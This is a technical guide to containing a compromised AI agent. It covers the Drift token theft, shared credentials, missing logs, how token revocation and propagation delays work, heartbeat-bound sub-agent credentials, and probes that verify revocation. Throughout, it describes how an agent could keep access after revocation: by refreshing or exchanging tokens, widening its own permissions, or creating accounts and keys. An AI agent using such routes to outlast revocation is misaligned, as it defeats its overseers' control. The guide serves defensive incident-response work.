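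On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the connection between Drift and Salesforce. Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two products, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that its notice did not mention the token theft. A customer who followed the instructions could reasonably have thought they had nothing more to do.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google corrected this on 28 August, after finding that the attackers also held tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. Also on 28 August, Salesforce blocked Drift from connecting to its main platform, to Slack and to Pardot, its marketing product.

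The revocation on 20 August therefore covered only one of many kinds of connection. CyberScoop counts 58 outside tools that Drift could connect to, while Krebs on Security reports stolen tokens for "hundreds" of services, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two figures. Tokens for other services may have kept working for at least another eight days. In its account, Google doesn't say whether anybody used them in that time.

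### What Drift's customers still had to replace

Neither Salesloft nor Salesforce could do all of the remaining work for customers. Larsen and colleagues told customers to revoke and replace the keys, passwords and tokens for every service they had connected to Drift. Customers also had to search their own stolen data for secrets, because the attackers were searching it too. Google saw the attackers looking for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company.

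Cloudflare used Salesforce for customer support, and its customers sometimes pasted Cloudflare API tokens into their support messages. On 17 August the attackers copied the text of those messages. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it used tools to search the text for known credential formats and random-looking strings, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens.

A token authorised for Drift gave access to Salesforce, where Cloudflare's support messages contained keys to its customers' accounts. Revoking the Drift token did not disable those keys. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August and says it replaced the 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August. They therefore remained usable for at least nine days after the attackers took them, though Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving them.

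Cloudflare's search was well suited to finding Cloudflare tokens, but it would have been less reliable for an ordinary password or a key to another company's product in the same messages. Cloudflare evidently recognised this, because it told customers to treat anything they had shared through support as compromised. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, took a similar approach. Parekh (2025), in *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data*, reports that the company revoked the API keys it found in support cases and recommended that all customers replace theirs.

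Some secrets may have escaped all these searches. Less than three months after the Drift theft, Salesforce detected unusual activity involving apps from another supplier, Gainsight, and Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances, according to CyberScoop. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have reached 285 instances using secrets taken in the Drift breach, according to teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts*. The group has reason to exaggerate, and in September 2025 Larsen had told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence linking it to the Drift theft. But its claim is what one would expect if some of the stolen secrets still worked after the original tokens stopped working.

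### Shared credentials

A graph search only works if responders can tell what the compromised agent did with each credential. They often can't when several agents or programs share a credential, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

Suppose the company's nightly payroll export uses the same database password as the billing agent. The database log records the same user name for both. Network addresses may distinguish them, but not if both programs run on the same machine or the attacker has moved to the payroll server. If responders can't tell the two apart, they have to assume that the agent created any new account logged under that name until somebody proves otherwise, so the list can include accounts that the payroll export created legitimately.

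Drift's customers had a version of this problem, since the thieves' queries reached Salesforce through the same connection that Drift used for its normal work. Larsen and colleagues published network addresses and program names to help tell the thieves' queries from Drift's. But the sender supplies the program name and can change it, so a query with no listed name could still be theft. One of the listed names belongs to python-requests, a very common piece of software, so a match on that name would not prove theft either.

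Sharing a credential also makes people reluctant to revoke it. Changing the database password cuts off the billing agent, but it also stops payroll until someone updates the export. Saul describes customers who suffered more damage from the containment than from the attacker, because nobody had worked out beforehand which business functions depended on which components. He recommends keeping an inventory that links every credential to a business function and a human owner, with a tested revocation procedure.

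Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues for giving each agent its own identity instead of shared credentials. Kolhe works on Okta's AI agent products and has a commercial interest, but the advice seems right. Separate identities would let responders distinguish the billing agent from payroll in the database log and remove one without affecting the other.

If payroll shares a password with the agent, responders to an incident can give payroll a new password before revoking the old one. This avoids a payroll outage but leaves the agent's access open in the meantime. A short delay may be acceptable for a credential that only reads a public price list, but it is much harder to justify for one that can create accounts, because the agent may use that time to create more credentials that responders must add to the list.

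### When the logs are missing

Saul notes in the slides that investigators will not have evidence that nobody collected before the incident. A secret store's read log may have been switched off, or a service may keep logs for only 30 days when the compromise began 60 days ago. Attackers also delete evidence. At Cloudflare, they removed the export job 24 seconds after the copying ended, and the company had to reconstruct events from the remaining logs.

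If responders can't establish what the agent read, they can fall back on rotating every credential it could have read, which means issuing replacements and revoking the old ones. They then need to know only what the agent's permissions allowed, not which files it opened. Cloudflare did this even though it had useful logs. It disconnected all outside services from Salesforce and gave them new secrets before reconnecting them, and it replaced credentials for its other outside services as a precaution.

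Rotating every credential is slow and can cause outages, so responders need to know which programs use each one before they replace it. They also need to cut off the agent's access to the secret store first. Otherwise the agent, or someone with a copy of its credentials, can read the replacements.

Rotating existing credentials does not remove those the agent created. If the agent added a user account, replacing every password in the secret store does not affect that account, because its password was never in the store. GitGuardian advises checking sign-in and access logs for new keys, accounts and role assignments after a rotation, but this is little help if those logs are missing.

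Responders can fill part of the gap by exporting a list of all current users, API keys, SSH keys and OAuth grants from each system and asking somebody to account for each one. They can disable whatever nobody claims, and compare the list with a backup from before the incident to see which entries are new. They have to check individual keys as well as accounts, since an agent may have added its own SSH key to a real employee's account. This method finds only what still exists, so it would miss an account that the agent created, used to copy more secrets and then deleted.

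Responders can easily underestimate what an agent could have read if they check only its current permissions. The agent may have had broader access last month, and if it had administrator rights, it could have widened its own access and then changed it back. If the agent was ever an administrator of a system and no logs show what it did there, responders should rotate every credential stored on that system.

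## Revoking credentials and working out how long they still work

After responders revoke a credential, one system may refuse it within seconds while another accepts it for an hour, mostly because downstream systems check credentials differently. For example, the billing agent's access token works at both the ledger API and the document gateway, but the ledger API validates the token locally, while the gateway checks it with the issuer.

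### Two ways to check a token

Most self-contained tokens use a format called JSON Web Token. Each has a header that names the signing key, a set of claims (who holds the token, which systems it is for and when it expires), and a digital signature over both. When the billing agent requests last month's charges, the ledger API goes through these steps:

1. It reads the key's name in the header and finds the matching public key in its saved copy of the issuer's key list.
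2. It uses that key to check the signature, which shows that nobody has altered the token since the issuer signed it.
3. It checks that the claims name the right issuer, and the ledger API as a destination.
4. It compares the expiry time with its own clock, often allowing a few minutes' tolerance because clocks on different machines disagree.
5. It checks that the token's permissions cover the request.

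The ledger API could do all of this with the issuer switched off. The result depends on the token, the saved key and the clock, and revoking the token changes none of them.

The document gateway uses token introspection, defined in the internet standard RFC 7662. It sends the token to a web address at the issuer, along with its own credential to show that it's allowed to ask. The issuer looks up the token and replies with a message whose "active" field is true or false. The gateway refuses the request if the field is false; otherwise it checks the destination and permissions before handling the request. The issuer doesn't have to explain whether an inactive token is expired, unknown or revoked.

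Introspection adds a network trip to each request and makes the gateway depend on the issuer being up. Many systems therefore save each answer and reuse it for a short time. RFC 7662 permits this until the token expires, but warns that a revoked token can keep working for as long as the saved answer is reused.

### What revocation at the issuer changes

Another standard, RFC 7009, describes how a program requests revocation by sending a token to its issuer, which marks the token as invalid in its own records. The standard has no step in which the issuer notifies downstream systems. The gateway's next check with the issuer will show that the token is invalid, but the ledger API never checks with the issuer, so the revocation has no effect there.

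RFC 7009 also specifies that issuers return the same success code for an unrecognised token as for a revoked one, on the reasoning that the token is useless either way. A responder who accidentally pastes in half a token will therefore get a success code.

Revoking one token can also leave related tokens working. When a program revokes a refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval, if it can revoke access tokens. But the issuer may leave the refresh token working when a program revokes only an access token. Responders should therefore start with the refresh token and the client secret.

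Okta requires a disabled agent's existing tokens to be revoked separately, and that revocation works only at downstream systems that check the tokens with Okta. Okta's kill switch has no automatic trigger, so a customer needs monitoring alerts and a person ready to act on them. The residual window starts only at revocation, so any delay before then extends the agent's total time with access.

Immediate, global revocation is not always possible for tokens that downstream systems check on their own, according to NIST's draft guidance for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). Galluzzo and Regenscheid also warn that one compromised login often has many valid access tokens, and that cutting off all of them may be technically impossible. The draft, NIST IR 8587, dates from December 2025 and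 was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST's website still listed it as an initial public draft in May, so the details may change.

### Ways to shorten the window

Responders can choose between several measures, but most of them work only if somebody set them up before the incident.

| Measure | Time until it works | Cost | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short token lifetimes | Remaining lifetime plus clock tolerance | More renewals at the issuer | An issuer outage stops work sooner |
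| Deny list of revoked tokens | Until each downstream system fetches the new list | Every system needs code to fetch and check the list | None, if the list is accurate |
| Removing the signing key | Until each system refreshes its saved keys | A new key, and new tokens for everybody | Everyone whose token used the old key has to get another |
| Pushed revocation events | Delivery and processing time | Every system needs a receiver that acts on events | Usually limited to the named account |
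| Continuous access evaluation | Seconds to minutes | Works only at participating services | Usually limited to the named account |
| Cloud policy against sessions issued before a set time | Seconds to a few minutes | Somebody needs permission to edit the role | Everyone using the role has to start a new session |

A deny list is the least disruptive of these because it can revoke individual tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that issuers consider the Token Status List, a draft standard for publishing the status of many tokens in one file. But a deny list can't include tokens forged with a stolen signing key, because the issuer has no record of them.

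To stop forged tokens, responders have to remove the signing key from the published list and have downstream systems discard their saved copies. Routine key rotation doesn't stop forged tokens immediately, because the issuer keeps the old key valid alongside the new one for a while so that nobody notices the change. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend this overlap for routine rotations.

With pushed events, the issuer notifies downstream systems instead of waiting for them to ask. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, sets out how organisations exchange these messages. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific events, such as session revocation. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that agencies consider this approach but note that its value depends on which signals the parties send, and how promptly and accurately they send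 them. A downstream system that receives an event but has no code to act on it will keep accepting the token.

Continuous access evaluation applies the same idea within Microsoft's products. It lets services such as the Graph API reject an unexpired token soon after an administrator disables the account in Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it. But AWS's permission system, IAM, evaluates a role's permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything leaves the agent with a valid credential that can't do anything. The instructions in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* work this way, despite the title.

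The "Revoke active sessions" button adds a policy of this kind to the role. The policy denies access to every session that began before a cut-off, which is set about 30 seconds in the future to give the policy time to spread. An agent that can still assume the role can get a new session after the cut-off. The policy also doesn't affect AWS's long-term access keys. It affects every legitimate user of the role, and AWS warns that some may lose unsaved work.

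AWS recommends a narrower denial that names the user or session. One option is to use the "source identity", a label that a program can attach when it starts a session. The label can't be changed afterwards and carries over if the program uses the session to take on a second role, so one rule can cover a whole chain of sessions. But responders can't add the label to a session that has already started.

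An agent that can edit its own permissions is harder to stop. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* reports that only an organisation-level denial reliably contained such an identity in its AWS tests, though the company sells a product based on that method.

### Documented and measured delays

Large cloud services keep copies of their permission data on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all. AWS explains that its management interface shows a change immediately, while the servers that allow or refuse requests start applying it later. An administrator who reloads the page and sees the new policy therefore knows that it was saved, but not that every server is enforcing it.

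*Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a study by Leon for the security company Aikido, measured how long Google accepts a deleted key. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created an API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until they had all failed for several minutes. Google's console displayed a warning on deletion that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests", but Google still accepted some requests for 8 to 23 minutes. Leon reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix".

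Evidence about other providers is thinner. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a personal blog post from February 2026, timed changes at several companies, mostly in single runs. GitHub added emergency controls in August 2026 but published no timing with them.

| Service and action | Delay | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Okta: disabling an AI agent | Existing tokens last until expiry unless an administrator revokes them | Okta, no date given |
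| Microsoft Entra: disabling a user | About 9 seconds in one run | *Exploring Eventual Consistency*, February 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud: adding a deny policy | At least 6 seconds in one run | *Exploring Eventual Consistency*, February 2026 |
| AWS: changing a role or policy | "Several seconds or longer" | AWS, no date given |
| Google Cloud: changing a policy | Typically about 2 minutes, possibly longer | Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, no date given |
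| Google Cloud: changing group membership | Several minutes, possibly hours | Google Cloud, no date given |
| Google API key: deletion | About 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 | Leon, no date given |
| Newer Gemini API key: deletion | About 1 minute | Leon, no date given |
| Google service account key: deletion | About 5 seconds | Leon, no date given |

"We deleted the key" is too vague for an incident record because the three kinds of Google key keep working for different lengths of time after deletion. Someone who assumed that every Google credential behaves like a service account key could be wrong by more than 20 minutes. Access also faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 5% in another.

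None of the measured figures is a guaranteed maximum. Leon limited the rate of requests to spare Google's systems and accepts that faster requests might have found a longer window. The article recommends allowing 30 minutes, which seems a sensible margin over the results of ten trials. The Entra figure needs a wider margin because, according to the blog post, Microsoft's documentation allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. The test also used a person's account, so an agent's application identity may behave differently.

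AWS's pages give different estimates of how long policy updates take to apply. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives "a few minutes." Responders should plan around the longer estimate.

In Google Cloud, removing a member from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding one. If the agent got its access through a group, responders will probably cut it off sooner with a policy that denies the agent directly.

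According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, the August controls let enterprise owners and organisation administrators act against one type of credential, such as personal access tokens or SSH keys, and limit some of these actions to one user. Previously, the emergency action applied to all of a user's credentials at once. A team can now delete an agent's access tokens without disabling SSH keys that the team still trusts.

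GitHub distinguishes between deauthorizing a credential, which withdraws its single sign-on approval, and revoking or deleting it. A deauthorized token still exists and may work for anything outside the company's single sign-on, so responders dealing with a stolen token should normally delete it. The audit log records each action, but this doesn't prove that GitHub now rejects the token. GitHub also emails the affected user, so a compromised agent that reads that mailbox could learn what responders have done.

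### Calculating the residual window

For a downstream system that asks the issuer, the longest residual window is:

**window = propagation delay + cache time**

The propagation delay is how long the revocation takes to reach all the issuer's servers. The cache time is how long the downstream system may reuse the result of an earlier credential check.

For a self-contained token, the calculation has to include any new token the agent might obtain after the revocation:

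**window = refresh delay + token lifetime + clock tolerance**

The refresh delay is how long one of the issuer's servers might still accept the refresh token after it is revoked. If the agent can exchange the access token for another credential, responders add that credential's lifetime and any clock tolerance that applies to it, and do the same for each further exchange. The residual window for the whole incident is the longest window among all the agent's possible routes to access.

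Suppose responders revoke the billing agent's refresh token, access tokens and client secret at 14:00:00. The issuer needs 10 seconds to update all the servers that the document gateway queries to check whether a token is active. Just before the last server updates, the gateway may receive a final "active" answer, which it can reuse for 60 seconds. The gateway may therefore accept a revoked access token until 14:01:10, a window of 70 seconds.

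Access to the ledger API can last much longer. The issuer's refresh service may accept the refresh token for another 30 seconds, so the agent could get a new 60-minute access token at 14:00:30. That token would expire at 15:00:30, but the ledger API allows 5 minutes for clock differences and may accept it until 15:05:30.

The agent can also exchange that access token for a cloud session. If the cloud provider's token service allows the same 5 minutes, the agent can make the exchange at the last moment and get a session that lasts another 60 minutes.

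| Downstream system | Calculation | Longest window | Latest possible access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document gateway | 10 s + 60 s | 70 seconds | 14:01:10 |
| Ledger API | 30 s + 60 min + 5 min | 65 minutes 30 seconds | 15:05:30 |
| Cloud storage | 65 min 30 s + 60 min | 125 minutes 30 seconds | 16:05:30 |

The gateway's 70-second figure holds only if the issuer rejects every token that came from the revoked approval, including the one the agent obtained at 14:00:30. If the issuer revokes only the tokens it had on record at 14:00:00, the gateway will accept the new token for about an hour. Responders need to find out which of these their issuer does.

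A cloud policy can remove the longest window only if it also covers future sessions. If a responder clicks "Revoke active sessions" in AWS at 14:00:00, the policy denies sessions that began before about 14:00:30. The agent can still exchange its access token for a new session until 15:05:30, so the longest window would still be 125 minutes and 30 seconds.

Denying all actions to the role itself works better, because AWS applies that policy to both existing and later sessions. If nobody else uses the role, no legitimate user loses access. The policy should take effect within a few minutes, so the agent's access would then last longest at the ledger API. The API's operator can shorten that time too, by rejecting every token that names the billing agent. Rejecting only the tokens on the responders' list would miss the one the agent got at 14:00:30.

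The billing agent's two remaining credentials have no expiry time. The code-repository key works until somebody revokes it and the revocation reaches the code host's servers. The database password works until somebody changes it, but most databases don't check it again on connections that are already open, so responders also have to close the agent's existing connections.

All the inputs to these calculations are settings or promises, and some may be wrong. For example, an engineer may have raised the gateway's cache time from 60 seconds to 10 minutes during an outage and forgotten to change it back. The formula gives the earliest time responders can expect all the revoked credentials to be refused, but they still have to test whether they are.

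### Credentials that depend on a live parent

An agent that coordinates 50 sub-agents may give each of them a token valid for an hour. If the operator stops the coordinator, the sub-agents can carry on until their tokens expire. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working soon after the coordinator does, without anyone having to send a revocation. The paper is a preprint, and its sole author works for the security company SentinelOne.

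The parent creates a key for each child and keeps a separate key for signing heartbeats, which are short messages showing that the parent was running at a particular time. The design divides time into numbered intervals of, say, 10 seconds, and in each one the parent signs the interval's number and sends the result to its children. Each child's credential contains a cryptographic fingerprint that combines the parent's heartbeat key with the child's identifier, so a child can't use another parent's heartbeats.

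When a child makes a request, the downstream system sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with its latest heartbeat. The downstream system then makes four checks:

1. The heartbeat is recent enough.
2. The parent signed it.
3. The child's credential belongs to that parent.
4. The child signed the random number.

For this it needs a saved copy of the parent's public key and a clock, but no connection to the issuer. If the parent stops, the child's last heartbeat soon becomes too old. The longest window is:

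**window = maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error**

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a 10-second interval, the window is 40 seconds plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings, and 7.8 seconds with settings that should give at most 8. In one test with three levels of agents, the last refusal came at 8.16 seconds, over the same 8-second limit. Deochake counts this tiny excess as a pass, but it contradicts the claim that every configuration stayed within the limit.

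In another test, five workers running on GPT-4o-mini made 48 more tool calls in the 11.9 seconds after Deochake stopped their coordinator, and none after that. Workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of their test and could have continued. The abstract claims "zero post-revocation tool calls" during a prompt injection, but this refers to the time after the window has closed. The "90×" improvement it reports compares 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute certificate, which Deochake also considers, would be 7.5-fold.

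In this design, every sub-agent depends on its parent staying up and reachable. If heartbeats stop arriving for about 40 seconds, even legitimate sub-agents lose their access. Occasional missed heartbeats matter less. In a simulation that dropped 10% of them, downstream systems wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests.

A parent agent can sign heartbeats in advance so that its children survive an interruption. This weakens the main guarantee, although Deochake presents it as a way to avoid false refusals without weakening safety. After the operator stops the parent, the children can keep using the stored heartbeats until they run out, unless somebody distributes a new heartbeat key to every downstream system.

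Clock errors also affect how long a revoked credential keeps working. If a downstream system's clock is 30 seconds slow, the 40-second window becomes 70 seconds. If the clock is fast, the system may refuse legitimate agents. Ordinary time synchronisation keeps the error far below 30 seconds, so most companies can manage this, but someone has to monitor the clocks.

A compromised parent is a more serious problem. Anyone who steals its heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and stopping the attacker requires contacting every downstream system over the network. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that prevents copying. But an attacker who controls the parent's software may not need a copy, because the software can keep requesting signatures from the hardware until somebody cuts it off. The design therefore protects better against sub-agents left running after a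 shutdown than against a compromised parent.

Deochake suggests giving heartbeat-bound tokens a long formal lifetime, such as 24 hours, because missing heartbeats should end access much sooner. During a gradual rollout, however, a ledger API that checked signatures and expiry times but not yet heartbeats would accept a child's token for the full 24 hours. Cloud storage would need the heartbeat check too, or a 60-minute session that the agent obtained with a fresh heartbeat would keep working after the parent had stopped.

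### Whether short lifetimes make revocation checks unnecessary

Some engineers would skip these mechanisms and let tokens expire after 5 minutes. Downstream systems can then work without contacting the issuer, and responders only have to stop renewals. Galluzzo and Regenscheid see some merit in this. They recommend a limit of one hour for most tokens and note that refresh tokens let a provider interrupt access without making every access token revocable.

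But to stop renewals, the issuer has to check for revocation when the agent presents its refresh token. If the revocation takes 30 seconds to reach the issuer's servers, the agent can still get one more token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also require issuers to be able to end sessions after a suspected compromise, so they don't treat short lifetimes as a replacement for revocation.

Short lifetimes also help less than they appear to when an agent can use one credential to get another. If the billing agent's access tokens lasted 5 minutes instead of 60, the ledger API's window would fall from 65 minutes 30 seconds to 10 minutes 30 seconds, nearly half of it clock tolerance. But the agent could still use its last token to get a 60-minute cloud session, so the window at cloud storage would fall only from 125 minutes 30 seconds to 70 minutes 30 seconds. The issuer would also have to handle 12 times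 as many renewals. Shortening the access tokens would not change how long the database password or the code-repository key works.

Software can also do a lot in five minutes. Deochake's five workers together made about four calls a second after their coordinator stopped. At that rate they would make around 1,200 calls in five minutes, and any one of those calls might create a user account that never expires.

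Short token lifetimes are still useful because they limit the damage when responders miss a token or a revocation event isn't delivered. How much a company should rely on them depends on what the agent can do before its token expires. A payment system should make a fresh check with the issuer that the token is still valid before it lets an agent issue a refund or add a bank account, even if it relies on expiry for everything else.

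## Testing that each downstream system refuses the credential

The billing agent's longest residual window ends at 16:05:30 if every setting in the calculation is right. Responders check this by sending probes to the systems that used to accept the agent's credentials. They should start soon after the revocation at 14:00, because a token that still works at 14:10 shows them which system needs an emergency block. Only probes sent after the window has closed support the claim that the agent is contained.

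### How to run a probe

A probe needs a control credential, which is a valid credential of the same kind as the agent's. Responders send the same request once with each credential, so that only the credential differs.

1. Take the exact credential from a protected copy, such as a snapshot of the agent's memory that responders saved somewhere the agent could not reach.
2. Choose a harmless request that the credential used to permit, ideally one the agent itself made successfully.
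3. From a machine the agent never reached, send the request with the control credential, then with the agent's credential, then with the control again.
4. Find all three requests in the downstream system's own log.
5. Record the times, the full responses and a fingerprint of the agent's credential, but not the credential itself.

Suppose the responders probe the document gateway at 14:02, when its 70-second window should have closed. They request the title of one old contract with the control credential, then with the agent's access token, then with the control credential again. The gateway returns the title for both control requests and refuses the agent's token. All three requests appear in the gateway's log. The second control request would reveal an outage that began after the first.

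The copy of the credential has to be exact, because a token missing its last character fails just as a revoked one does. The control doesn't catch this mistake, since the responder may have copied the control correctly. For a self-contained token, responders can verify the copy's signature with the issuer's public key. Verification fails if any part of the signed token is missing or changed. For GitHub tokens, GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that the audit log stores a SHA-256 hash of the token behind each event, a fingerprint that can't practically be turned back into the token. Responders can hash their copy the same way, and if the result matches the hash beside the agent's earlier activity, the copy is right.

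The agent's own machine is a poor place to test from. The agent may have altered the machine's software, and responders have probably cut its network connection, in which case every request would fail whether or not the credential still worked. Requests from a clean machine can also fail misleadingly, because some systems accept requests only from listed network addresses. If that is the cause, the control credential will fail too.

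The control also has to suit the block that responders used. If they denied all actions to the agent's cloud role, any other session of that role will fail too, so the control needs a different role with the same read permission. If they denied only sessions that began before a cut-off, a newer session of the same role is ideal. If they removed a signing key, the control has to be signed with the new key. Whoever creates the control should limit it to the one harmless request and delete it afterwards.

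### What each pair of results means

| Agent's credential | Control credential | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Accepted | The system refused the agent's credential for this request, which supports the containment claim |
| Accepted | Accepted | The agent's credential still works |
| Refused | Refused | None, because an outage, a blocked path or a malformed request could explain both |
| Accepted | Refused | The agent's credential still works, and the control is faulty |

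If a request with the agent's token returns the contract, the token still works, whatever the control shows. The responders should resume revoking it immediately and investigate any fault in the control later. A refusal needs the control because a request can fail for many reasons besides revocation, which makes the three failed requests at OpenAI's rebuilt package service on 6 July hard to interpret.

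A team can also learn what a real revocation looks like at each system by creating a test credential, checking that it works, revoking it, trying it again and saving the response. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security company Pillar Security, recommends that teams verify that they can revoke credentials, and repeat relevant tests whenever an agent's models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. Karliner sells products in this field, but a rehearsal takes little effort and gives the team controls and sample refusals to use in an incident.

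### Finding the probe in the log

The downstream system's log entry shows that the request with the leaked token arrived. A successful control request is not quite enough to show this, because a security filter on the way might recognise the token and block only the request that carries it.

Responders can make their requests easy to find in the logs by putting a marker, such as an incident number, in the "user agent" field of a web request, which accepts any text. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists this field as part of its audit log entries, along with a request identifier and the token's hash.

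Some logs omit refused requests that responders need to see. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, the CloudTrail log for S3, AWS's file storage service, omits requests with invalid credentials but includes requests denied for lack of permission. S3's separate server access log includes both. A probe with an expired session may therefore be missing from CloudTrail, while a probe blocked by the responders' deny policy should appear there.

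The server access log can take a few hours to arrive. AWS warns that the log may miss some requests for about an hour after logging is switched on, so switching it on just before the probe is too late. If a rule on a company's private connection to S3 denies the request, the customer gets no record of it in either log.

Leon found that Google's console groups refused requests for every deleted key in a project under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN". A responder can therefore distinguish the probe from an old program still using another deleted key only by matching the time and number of requests.

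If a probe of the agent's credential leaves no log entry, checking for the refused request made with the revoked test credential can help explain why. If that request appears in the log but the probe does not, something probably stopped the probe before it reached the system. If neither appears, the system may not log failed logins. In either case, the log must be protected from the agent before anyone relies on it.

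### Which responses count as a rejection

Most downstream systems that agents use communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and return a three-digit status code for each request. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, defines most of the codes that matter here. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) adds more specific errors for bearer tokens, which anyone holding a copy can use.

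| Response | Meaning | Does it count as rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| 401 with "invalid_token" | The token is expired, revoked, malformed or otherwise invalid | Yes, if the copy is exact and the control works |
| 401 with no error name | The system may not have received a token | Not until the log shows that the token arrived |
| 403 with "insufficient_scope" | The token lacks permission for this request | No, and it may still work for other requests |
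| Any other 403 | The system understood the request and refused it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the credential | Only if the log links the refusal to the responders' own block |
| 400 | The request was malformed | No, except for "invalid_grant" when testing a refresh token |
| 404 | The item doesn't exist, or the system is hiding it | No |
| 407 | A proxy on the way wants its own login | No |
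| 429 | The sender made too many requests | No |
| 500 to 504 | The server, or a gateway in front of it, failed | No |
| Timeout or blocked connection | No answer came from the system | No |

A "no" in the table means the probe was inconclusive, not that the credential works. The responder has to fix the request or the path and try again.

The difference between 401 and 403 matters most. *401 Unauthorized*, a page on MDN's reference site for web developers, explains that systems return 403 when the credentials are valid but do not permit the action. A credential that gets a 403 may therefore still be live. Suppose the billing agent's access token can read charges but not delete them. A probe that tries to delete a charge gets a 403 while the token still works, and a responder could mistake that for a revocation.

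The main exception is a deny policy on a cloud role, where a 403 is the expected result. To count the 403 as evidence that access is blocked, responders should find a log entry showing that their policy caused the refusal, or show that the same request succeeded before they applied the policy.

A 404 from GitHub can also mislead. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, GitHub returns 404 when someone requests a private repository without proper authentication, to avoid confirming that the repository exists. But a working token can get a 404 too. In a 2021 post on GitHub's community forum, *404s for any authed request on REST API*, a user described getting a 404 when requesting a private repository with a personal access token. The response headers listed the token's permissions, including permission to delete repositories, so GitHub had evidently recognised the token. A responder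 who read only the status code could have wrongly concluded that the token no longer worked, when it could still do serious damage elsewhere. Asking GitHub which account the token belongs to is a better test than requesting a private repository.

Even a 401 with "invalid_token" doesn't show why the token failed. Oracle's *RESTlets and REST Web Services Authentication Errors* lists a single message, "Invalid login attempt", for tokens that are expired, revoked, malformed or invalid. To claim containment, a team only needs to show that the system refuses the token, so expiry is good enough. But a team that probes the ledger API at 15:06, after the agent's last access token has expired, should not report that revocation works there, because the ledger API never checks for it.

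### When something else looks like revocation

If a responder pastes the agent's token into a command and the terminal splits it over two lines, the gateway may receive only the first half and return 401 even if the full token still works. The control succeeds because it came from a file, and the log shows that both requests arrived. The results seem to show containment, but the responder never tested the agent's actual token. Checking the copy's signature or hash first would have revealed the mistake.

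A faulty path can also produce a 401. If a company proxy strips login details from outgoing requests, the gateway receives no token and returns that code. Jones and Hardt recommend that systems omit the error name when a request has no token, so a 401 with no error name is a warning that the token may not have arrived. The proxy strips the control credential too, so if the gateway refuses both credentials, the test is invalid.

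Test scripts often print "blocked" for any result other than a success, so a mistyped address or an unplugged cable looks the same as a revoked token. They can also report that a refused credential still works, because some services return the success code 200 with an error message or a login page in the body. Responders should keep the whole response and check whether it contains the data they requested.

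### What one refusal leaves untested

The billing agent has six credentials, and three systems accept its access token, so there are eight pairs of credential and system to test. Even a well-run probe of one pair covers only one request, on one route, at one time.

A code host may check credentials in different programs for web requests, code downloads and software packages, so responders should send one harmless request through each. To test write access without changing anything, they can use a dry-run option if the system has one, or send a request with a deliberate error in its contents. If the faulty request returns 401 with a made-up token but 422 (contents the server cannot process) with the agent's token, the agent's token has probably passed the login check and still works.

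Each type of credential also needs its own test. GitHub may refuse a user's access token but still accept their SSH keys, since a team can revoke either without the other.

**Open sessions.** A system that refuses new requests may still have a database connection that the agent opened before the revocation. Responders should list the system's open sessions, close the agent's and list them again. They can also test whether revocation ends open sessions by opening one with a spare credential, revoking that credential in the same way and checking whether the session still responds. If it does, the agent's sessions probably survived too, unless someone closed them separately.

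**Refresh and exchange endpoints.** Responders also need to test the issuer, because the agent may be able to replace a refused access token. They send the refresh token to the issuer and ask for a new access token. The billing agent's request must also include its client secret, and revoking the secret can hide a failure to revoke the refresh token. Oracle's *Response Errors in Step Two and in the Refresh Token Response* lists a 401 for failed client authentication and a separate error, "invalid_grant", for an invalid, expired or revoked refresh token. If responders have revoked the client secret, they may get only the 401, which doesn't show whether the refresh token was revoked too. If it wasn't, it could start working again when the agent's owner gives the same application a new secret.

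The better test is to create a temporary secret for the same application and send the old refresh token with it. If the token has been revoked, the issuer should return "invalid_grant". Using a different application's secret would make that result ambiguous, because TIBCO's *Token Validation Error* lists the same error for a token that belongs to another client. If the old token still works, the issuer returns a new access token and perhaps a new refresh token, which the responders have to add to their list and revoke.

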